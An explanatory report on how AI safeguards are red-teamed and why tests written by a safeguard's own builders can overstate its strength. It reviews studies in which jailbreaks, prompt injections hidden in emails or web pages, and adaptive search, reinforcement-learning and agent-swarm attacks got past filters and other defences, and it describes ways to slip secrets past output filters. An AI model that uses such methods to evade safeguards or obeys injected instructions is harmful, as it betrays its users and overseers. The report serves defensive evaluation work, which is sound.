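# Blind spots when AI developers write the attacks that test their own safeguards

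## Who tests AI safeguards, and what it means for test and defence to share an author

AI companies use safeguards to stop their systems from giving harmful help or obeying attackers. A safeguard can be training that teaches the model to refuse, a filter on its answers, or a rule about who may use it. To learn whether a safeguard holds, people attack it with permission, a practice called red teaming. They often report the results as a percentage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use such percentages to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a fix has worked.

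In many of these tests, the attackers work for the company that built the safeguard. In others, they are outsiders who use the company's list of forbidden tasks or its definition of a successful attack. In either case, the test could also miss a weakness that the builders overlooked, and the published figure would then make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

### Attacks, and how testers count them

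In a hypothetical example, a school gives its pupils a chatbot homework tutor that is allowed to explain anything but not to write their essays.

In a jailbreak, a model's own user prompts it in a way that gets past its safeguards. For example, a pupil might jailbreak an AI tutor by posing as a teacher who needs a sample essay for marking. The jailbreak is task-specific if the pose works only for essays on volcanoes, and universal if it works for nearly every essay title. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model that the US company released in June 2026, treats universal jailbreaks as the greater worry because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start again for each task.

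In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. For example, the tutor might open a page about volcanoes that contains invisible text instructing any AI to recommend the site's paid course. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompt injections, which defeat the user's intent, from jailbreaks, which defeat the intent of the model's designer. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that could harm the public, whereas a prompt injection can leak one person's private data or delete their files.

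Many safeguards include a safety classifier, a separate AI filter that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For the tutor, this could be a second model that checks every reply and withholds anything resembling a finished essay. A developer can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more innocent requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, whose cybersecurity classifiers have a wider "safety margin" than those of its earlier models.

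Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can be counted by attempts or by tasks. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten essay titles and gets twelve essays, spread over six titles. The rate is 12 per cent if counted by attempts and 60 per cent if counted by tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published rates generally give the share of goals that attackers reached, and that papers often leave the exact method of counting unclear.

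Attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack set is a list of known attacks that nobody alters for the safeguard under test, such as fifty phrasings that pupils passed around last year. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for a particular safeguard. For example, a tester might work out that the tutor's classifier looks for the layout of an essay, and so ask for the same text as a speech. Under the strict standard in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds the attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and accounts for any later changes to the defence.

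### The five channels

Attacks reach a developer by five routes, or channels. The usual arrangements look roughly like this:

| Channel | Who attacks | Who pays | Typical access | Who defines success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Employees, and AI attackers they build | The developer, in salaries | The widest, including unreleased versions | The developer |
| Contractor | Specialist firms and hired experts | The developer, by fee | Versions the developer supplies | Usually the developer |
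| Government institute | Public-sector specialists | The state | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The institute |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, by invitation or open sign-up | The developer, per accepted finding | The product itself or a special test interface | The developer's reward rules |
| Public competition | Anyone who enters | Organisers and sponsors, in prizes | A competition website | The organisers |

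Real programmes don't always fit a single row. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, set up a bounty on the Fable 5 safeguards with a private part and a public part. The private part was so hard that Anthropic continued it with hourly pay to keep participants engaged, which in effect made them contractors. Bounties also differ in what they reward. In 2025 Anthropic was offering substantial sums for universal jailbreaks of its defences, and it later opened a programme on the platform HackerOne where researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 for review.

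Access varies even more. Security researchers distinguish white-box access, where the attacker sees a model's parameters and internal states, from black-box access, where the attacker only sends inputs and reads the outputs. Access also varies within each category. In the Gray Swan bounty, participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's internal attacker, an AI agent, could do both, over as many as 400 turns.

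What testers can learn also depends on which version of the model they test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but reveals little about the product the public will get. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, including misuse detection and action against offending accounts, so testing all of them together has to wait until users already have access.

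In nearly every testing channel, the developer controls access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws together earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Even a government institute that chooses its own attacks may still depend on the company for access to the system it tests.

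### Four layers of author overlap

Author overlap is the degree to which a safeguard and its test have the same origins. It has four layers, and a test can have any of them without the others.

The most visible layer is people. The engineers who built the filter also attack it, or their colleagues do.

Test and defence can also share attack data. Builders train a classifier on examples of attacks, and the test may then use the same collection or fresh attacks from the same source. Anthropic trained the Fable 5 cyber classifiers partly on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers, and an internal automated red-teamer also supplied one of the tests. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) presents a similar double use as an advantage, in which a model learns to write varied attacks that are then used both to make other models safer and to evaluate them. This saves work,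 but someone has to keep the training attacks separate from the test attacks.

A third layer is deciding what the attackers must get the model to do and what counts as success. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive cyber tasks, based most of its red teaming on them, and gave some to outside firms. This was sensible because earlier Claude models without the new safeguards could usually complete the tasks, so a failed attempt would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, tested at its own discretion. At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities for testing because they know the model best, and outside experts then refine or broaden them.

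These lists should be checked more carefully than they usually are. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that an earlier study, by Chu and colleagues, had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, two were clearly harmless, and seven were borderline. That list made models look worse than they were, and a list can just as easily make them look better than they are.

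The last layer is the AI model that writes attacks and defences. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, its language model GPT-4 expanded the human red teamers' prompts into a larger set, and a classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system had refused or sufficiently rewritten the bad ones. Anthropic built its automated attacker for Fable 5 on a version of Claude Opus 4.7, an older model from the same family. Models that share training may share gaps and so miss the same attacks. This is more a plausible worry than an established effect, although Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour their own output.

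A developer can hire outside testers but still give them its own tasks and its own definition of success. Suppose the makers of the homework tutor list 40 essay titles and decide that an attack succeeds if the tutor produces a finished essay of at least 300 words in one reply. Their own attackers succeed on two titles, or 5 per cent of tasks. They then hire a firm whose staff have never worked on the tutor and use their own attacks and AI tools. The firm is given the same titles and the 300-word rule, and it succeeds on three titles. The company can truthfully say that independent testers broke the safeguard on only 7.5 per cent of tasks, even though it chose the tasks and the success rule itself.

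A pupil has been getting whole essays by asking for one paragraph at a time. The hired testers may well have noticed this method on their first afternoon, but their contract counts only cheating that happens in a single reply. The builders had assumed that cheating happens that way, and because of the success criterion, the outside test used the same assumption even though none of the builders took part in it.

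### Why overlap could hide weaknesses

Cryptographers faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and says that testers should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

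Builders may fail to break their own designs even though they know them best, so they may not be the ideal testers that this principle suggests. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier raised this objection in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, writing that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break (Schneier, 1998). The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law, but Charles Babbage had complained as early as 1864 that everyone who knew a little about ciphers felt sure he could construct one that nobody else could read.

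In *Schneier's Law*, a 2011 blog post, Schneier stresses that overconfident people go on to treat their own failure to break a system as evidence that it is unbreakable. His remedy for ciphers is years of analysis by the best cryptographers, and he extends the argument to security systems in general. Taken with Kerckhoffs, this suggests that a good test needs someone other than the builder who has the builder's knowledge. AI safeguards rarely get years of analysis. Anthropic expects the Fable 5 classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

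The simplest way a builder's test could go wrong is by resting on the same assumptions as the design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Almost all the builders had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences, using only well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the builders had run. They found that builders had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without asking how to change it for the new one.

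This is good evidence that builders' tests fall short even when the builders mean well and have the tools they need. It is weaker evidence that the tests fell short because the builders wrote them, since the second team also had long practice in breaking defences.

A defence trained on a particular attack can adapt to that attack's peculiarities and remain vulnerable to others. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that using the same attack in training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack was once the strongest available. Generating new attacks automatically only partly solves this problem. OpenAI reports that automated red teamers have often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that do not work.

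Builders who test their own defence may also stop too early. Carlini and colleagues write that after months spent on a defence, it is easy to assume that it works, especially once the standard attacks fail. But attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them, and a builder who sees the hoped-for result has little reason to look for the mistake. Failing to find a flaw is also weak evidence that none exists. A million random trials have less than one chance in a thousand of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask builders to change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to show that their own defence is ineffective.

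Builders may also want a good result for financial or reputational reasons. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that one reason to bring in outsiders is to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest." But a contractor with no author overlap at any layer may still want a good result because they hope for another contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that a company's internal audit is not independent enough on its own, that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies concerned. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It also calls for more research on when and how evaluators give way to these pressures, so the size of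 the effect on AI testing is still unknown.

Developers' own tests are still useful. Internal teams can start before a model is ready to show outsiders, and they can test where legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away. With full access to the model, they may also find flaws that a bounty hunter limited to a chat window could not.

### Measuring the gap

Inflation is the amount by which a safeguard looks stronger in its builders' test than in an independent test of the same safeguard:

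inflation = independent attack success rate − builders' attack success rate

Both rates must count the same thing, either attempts or tasks, and inflation is the difference between them in percentage points. If builders break a safeguard on 5 per cent of tasks and outsiders break it on 35 per cent, inflation is 30 points. Inflation can be negative if the builders' attacks are stronger than the outsiders'.

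A positive figure does not prove that authorship caused the gap, because differences in effort or access can produce the same gap. Few tests allow the comparisons needed to separate these causes. The way successes are counted can also produce a gap, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for repeated tries. If each try at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1 per cent chance per try and 392 tries, a number they take from a published comparison of attack methods, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent.

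The effect is large. Chu and colleagues put 160 supposedly forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, once each with no jailbreak, and reported success on 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues later put the same plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and at least one try succeeded for 83 per cent. The two teams used different judges, which may account for some of the difference. Still, if the first figure had come from a builder and the second from an outsider, subtracting the first from the second would have shown 52 points of inflation, even though nobody had devised an attack.

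Judges, whether people or AI models, also make errors, and these do not cancel out. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The measured success rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose attackers succeed half the time in each of two tests. On average, a judge with *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 will report a success rate of 60 per cent, and one with *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 will report 46 per cent. The reported rates differ by 14 percentage points even though both judges are right 80 per cent of the time.

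The condition of "the same safeguard" is also hard to meet. The public part of the Gray Swan bounty ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with defences similar to Fable 5's, but one component was specific to each model, and Anthropic lists this difference among its reasons for caution.

The success criterion poses the most awkward problem, because it can itself be the blind spot. If a third group tests the homework tutor, drops the 300-word rule and asks whether a teacher would accept the assembled text as a pupil's essay, it might succeed on 24 of the 40 titles, or 60 per cent. Subtracting the builders' 5 per cent gives 55 points, but the two rates measure different things. Judging the builders' old transcripts by the new rule as well would make the rates comparable, but this requires detailed records, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that such repairs after the fact are often infeasible. Some outside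 tests give no rate to compare. For example, a government institute may report only one working jailbreak and the hours it took to find, which shows that a weakness exists.

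## Twelve published defences attacked again by other researchers

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks got past all twelve, and succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the tasks against most of them. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several smaller organisations, and most had no part in building the defences. But they changed much more than who wrote the attacks, so the change of attacker can't explain the whole difference in success rates.

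### Four kinds of defence

Of the twelve defences, the study tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a stranger might send an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice, knowing that an assistant reads the recipient's inbox to answer questions about it. The ten defences are meant to stop the assistant from obeying the instruction.

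Prompting defences only change the text the model receives. Spotlighting adds markers so the model can tell trusted text from outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's question after the emails to keep the model focused on it. RPO, a jailbreak defence, adds a passage that an algorithm has tuned against known and newly generated attacks.

Other builders train the model itself on examples of attacks, hoping it will also learn to resist attacks outside those examples. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection.

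Filters are safety classifiers. In the inbox example, a filter would check each email for signs of an attack. The study covered Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the assistant still tries to forward the invoice, the instruction must have come from the email.

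### Four ways to look for an attack

All the new attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it worked, keeps the promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The attacks differ in who or what proposes the text.

Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes of wording that would push it towards the forbidden answer. They need white-box access and are still unreliable for language models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested a gradient method and a search method on a small open model. The gradient method succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time and the search method 45.2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues used gradients only against RPO.

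In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and is rewarded when they work, which trains it to write more like them. Nasr and colleagues started from a model without safety training. This probably helped, since Hofer and colleagues found that safety-trained attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks.

Search methods improve a pool of candidate texts without changing the attacking model. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier candidates, another model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the process could query the target up to 800 times per task.

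People were the fourth source of attacks, through a public competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers can also earn high scores without showing anything useful about a defence. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to do this by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

### The results

For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work. The rates below are mostly by task.

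| Defence | Kind | Original or static result | New result | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Search |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% (96% with gradients) | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Training | Near zero | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
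| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence | Search |

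A dash means the study's text has no earlier percentage. The static figures for the filters and MELON come from the team's own reruns of the standard attack in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents. In these tests, the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B.

Static attack results depend heavily on which model the defence protects. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded on 30 per cent of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and on none against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. A static result of zero for GPT-5 Mini with a defence is therefore no evidence that the defence works. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the standard attack's success only from 30 to 28 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections.

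GPT-5 Mini also resisted the new attacks better. Search succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks with no defence, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 47 per cent with Spotlighting, so both defences seem to have helped on this model. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring high success rates here too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also makes an assistant much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of ordinary user tasks without it and 39 per cent with it.

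The number of tries explains part of the gap, because the standard attack is one fixed text and the search could try hundreds. But most successful searches were short. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, and with PIGuard, 46. The search also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would usually not see.

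### The human competition

More than 500 people entered the competition. They attacked a range of models and defences through a website that showed them the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked. Nobody told them whether a defence was present. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), so entrants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

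The entrants and the search method attacked the same 29 scenarios, each of which paired one task and defence with a particular model. The search method found a successful attack in 69 per cent of the scenarios, and at least one entrant found one in every scenario.

A crowd's success rate rises with its size, just as one attacker's rate rises with the number of tries, so the crowd's higher rate is weak evidence that people are much better attackers than the search program. If 200 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent. The search program had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If its failures were pure chance, three runs would have raised its success rate from 69 per cent to about 97 per cent. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others.

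Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent of the scenarios, slightly more than the search method, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search method did. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The competition's results look very different when counted by attempts. In one challenge, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4 per cent succeeded against the same model with MELON. MELON looks strong by that measure, but the collective figure would matter more to an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

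### What changed besides the authors

Nasr and colleagues mainly changed three of the four layers of author overlap: the people, the attacks and the attacking models. They added some benchmarks but kept the tasks and success criteria close to those in the original papers, so their study could easily have inherited any blind spot in the builders' definition of success.

The new team was not fully independent either. One member, Chawin Sitawarin, had co-written StruQ, and the study cites work by another, Sander Schulhoff, as its reference for Prompt Sandwiching. Several members work for Google, which makes Model Armor. These ties do not seem to have protected the three defences. In the headline result for each, the new attacks succeeded on at least 90 per cent of tasks.

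Many of the weak original tests used attacks that the defence builders had not written. Nasr and colleagues complain that defence papers commonly reuse fixed public lists of attacks, or run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, came with the benchmark. In those cases the builders' mistake was choosing an easy test, and an independent group that ran the same public list would have got the same reassuring number.

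The outsiders also used more computing power. They assumed an attacker with a lot of it, reasoning that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer real security. That is a reasonable way to judge a defence, but it makes the gap between their results and the builders' harder to interpret, because a builder with the same computing power and tools might have found the same attacks.

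In the study, search succeeded against MELON on 76 per cent of tasks without any information about how the defence worked. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it reached 95 per cent by writing instructions that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second run. MELON's builders had that knowledge from the start, but it added only 19 points, and most of the attack's success didn't depend on it.

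The team chose which defences to attack, so twelve out of twelve is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. They left out designs that plan the assistant's actions before it reads any outside text, because the team's attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. That technical reason is sound, and they add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. But the study therefore did not test a class of defence that includes CaMeL, which five of its fourteen authors had helped to create.

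The study is therefore strong evidence that developers learn very little about a defence from a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about how well developers would do if they attacked their own defences with as much effort as the outside researchers did.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they broke more defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the thirteen defences described in the previous section.

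The 2020 study is better evidence than the 2025 one on whether it matters who writes the attacks, because almost all the builders of the defences it tested had already run their own adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that by 2025 most builders of language-model defences were no longer running strong adaptive tests, and consider the state of testing worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

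Carlini took part in all four studies and Tramèr in the last two. An ordinary outside contractor might find far less than they did.

Some of the lessons from image classifiers don't carry over to language models. Simple programs broke image defences more reliably than any person could, and researchers later combined several of them into a standard test called AutoAttack. Against language models in 2025, skilled people were often still better attackers than programs. The lesson about training does seem to carry over. Image classifiers gained meaningful protection only from training that generated new attacks as it went, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

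### Whether builders know their weak points best

Nasr and colleagues still advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, because "you are often in the best position to find its weaknesses." They also ask builders to make it easy for other people to attack the defence.

The argument is that a builder knows which assumptions the design rests on and can start by attacking those, while an outsider has to discover them first. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives a small example. Munirathinam built an open-source set of injection detectors, one of which compares incoming text with known attack phrases and allows for listed synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none after Munirathinam rewrote them using synonyms missing from the list. Another detector looks for sudden changes in writing style but ignores any text shorter than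 100 tokens. It caught all 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam shortened them.

The full set of detectors did catch all 20 shortened attacks. But Munirathinam designed those attacks to beat only the style detector, so the result doesn't show how well the full set would do against an attacker trying to beat all the detectors.

The same project shows how a builder's knowledge can make a test too easy. The style detector got a perfect score on a benchmark that Munirathinam built knowing what the detector measured. It then missed all 30 attacks in a later set of documents written without that tailoring. The benchmark's attacks were loud, capitalised commands inside calm business prose, while the later attacks matched the tone of the surrounding text.

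Knowing a defence's design clearly helps someone who is really trying to break it, but it may do harm when they are writing a benchmark to show that the defence works, even if they mean to be fair.

### Tests of newer defences in 2026

The 2026 tests of prompt-injection defences are more often adaptive, but the attackers still range from outside researchers to the defences' own builders. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites an injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. When PIGuard defended GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the attack success rate by task rose from zero with the standard attack to 28 per cent with the rewritten ones.

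Two of the six authors, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, had co-written PIGuard, so they published a damaging result about their own filter. That result was still 43 points below the outsiders' 71 per cent. The two tests used different protected models, overlapping but different tasks and very different budgets, so it is not possible to say how much of the difference, if any, comes from authorship.

Ma and colleagues also told their attacking program why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard had scored it. The program's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent. It had concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts became worse at persuading the assistant. More information had helped against MELON, so the benefit of knowing about a defence seems to depend on how the attacker uses that knowledge.

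Defences that limit what an assistant may do, whatever it has read, held up better. Progent works out a set of permitted actions from the user's request. ROPE and CaMeL track where information came from, and can block a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email. Rewording the email doesn't change where the number came from, which is a good technical reason to expect these designs to resist adaptive attacks. They can also prevent the assistant from doing useful work, and CaMeL did so the most on four of the five models tested. *AutoDojo* shares four of its six authors with ROPE, so ROPE's good result still needs an independent test.

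Other researchers have published one further attack on Progent. Its developers had already attacked the part they thought most vulnerable, a language model that can widen the list of permitted actions, and reported success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked the same part with their own method and succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attack.

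This appears to be a case with no inflation, but Narisetty and colleagues used one attack template and a small, weak model as the assistant. They suspect that disguising the instruction to get it past Progent also made the assistant less likely to follow it. They work for a company that is building a product on the same principle, so they had some reason to welcome a good result. They acknowledge the test's limits and don't claim it settles the question.

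In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and built an automated attacker to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each, although most had leaked very little in the first 25 rounds. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

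This zero means less than it appears to, because the filter and the program that scores leaks both look for exact pieces of the hidden text. If the chatbot spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the filter would let it through and the scoring program would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their discussion of future work. The number of attacks is also unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

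The authors had set up the defences, written the attacker and chosen the success criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both sides of the main experiment, and most of the authors work for a company that sells AI security testing. None of this weakens their finding that the other defences failed, because a leaked secret shows a failure whoever extracts it. A result of zero leaks depends much more on the quality of the attacks and on the scoring.

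Some builders have become more careful about such zeros. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tested it with a published attack program that learns from its successes. In most configurations the program had no successes to learn from. The paper left those runs out of its results instead of reporting a perfect score, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran six adaptive attack methods from earlier work, and success rates rose above the static level for every type of defence it compared. Borrowing attack programs reduces the overlap in attack methods, although the builders still decide how to run them.

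*PISmith* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models, and used it in training GPT-5.6. The attacker had to keep finding new weaknesses as the defenders improved. This resembles training that worked for image classifiers. On its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, OpenAI reported several times fewer failures than with the previous model. OpenAI produced the attacks, the training and the reported result, so attacks by outsiders would be a better test of how far the protection extends.

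The clearest evidence on attacker strength comes from Google DeepMind, where Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked several versions of the company's own Gemini models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They note that human red teaming may be close to saturation, because attacks carried over from a public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models. But people wrote those attacks for other models, so replaying them is a static test that can't show what the same people would find if they attacked the new models directly.

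Kurakin and colleagues used sixteen AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. In each of 100 tasks, the agents tried to make the target model take one harmless action that the user had not asked for. The team switched off the protections outside the model. Attackers powered by three weaker Gemini models failed on every task against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, within 150 attempts per task. Attackers powered by Argon itself succeeded on 13 tasks within the same limit and on 34 when the limit rose to 320. The people, the tasks and the success criterion stayed the same. If the team had tested only the three weaker attackers, it would have reported that no attack on Argon succeeded.

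## AI agents: a published attack set, government testers and a public competition

Most of the prompt-injection tests described so far were attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser. Many researchers test agents on AgentDojo with its standard attack. In January 2025, government testers from the United States and Britain replaced that attack with their own. Two months later, almost 2,000 members of the public began attacking agents for prize money. The attacks came from outside the companies that built the models, but developers now report their models' scores on benchmarks made from the competition entries.

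### How AgentDojo works

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024. It simulates four settings where an agent might work: a bank, a travel booking service, the workplace chat program Slack, and an office with email, calendar and cloud storage. The agent can send messages or move money, but only inside the simulation.

Each test pairs a harmless request from the user, such as summarizing unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending a copy of the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email, and the agent comes across it while working for the user.

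Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. Hofer and colleagues point out that this avoids the unreliability of AI judges. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary request, to check that it can do them. Otherwise, an agent unable to send a calendar file would appear to have resisted an attack that told it to send one.

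The first version of AgentDojo had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes its attacks as relatively simple and suggests that better ones could be added later. Florian Tramèr, one of its creators, had already helped to break thirteen published image defences, so the team probably did not choose simple attacks for lack of skill.

AgentDojo's tasks and scoring program work with any attack text, so a score means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it. The benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers.

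### The government exercise of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how its staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in the simulated office, then tested them on tasks they had held back. AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

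The model and the simulated office stayed the same, but the attackers and the kind of attack both changed. The government team adapted its attacks to this version of Claude. AgentDojo's creators could not have done so, because AgentDojo came out four months before the model.

The 70-point gap mainly measures the benefit of adapting an attack to its target. It is not inflation as defined earlier, because neither figure is Anthropic's and outsiders wrote both sets of attacks. An Anthropic team that put in the same work might also have reached 81 per cent.

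Some details of the method may have favoured the new attacks. CAISI mentions holding back user tasks but not attackers' tasks, so the team may have tuned the attacks' wording to the particular actions it wanted. It also reports only the best of the new attacks, though it did the same for the old ones. However, the team wrote the new attacks for the office setting, and they also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings.

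CAISI separately measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate on five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each task to 80 per cent with 25.

That rise is smaller than the formula for repeated tries would suggest. If every attempt in every case had the same 57 per cent chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have reached almost 100 per cent. But about a fifth of the cases held out through all 25 attempts. Attacks succeed almost at once in some cases and hardly ever in others, so the average success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly.

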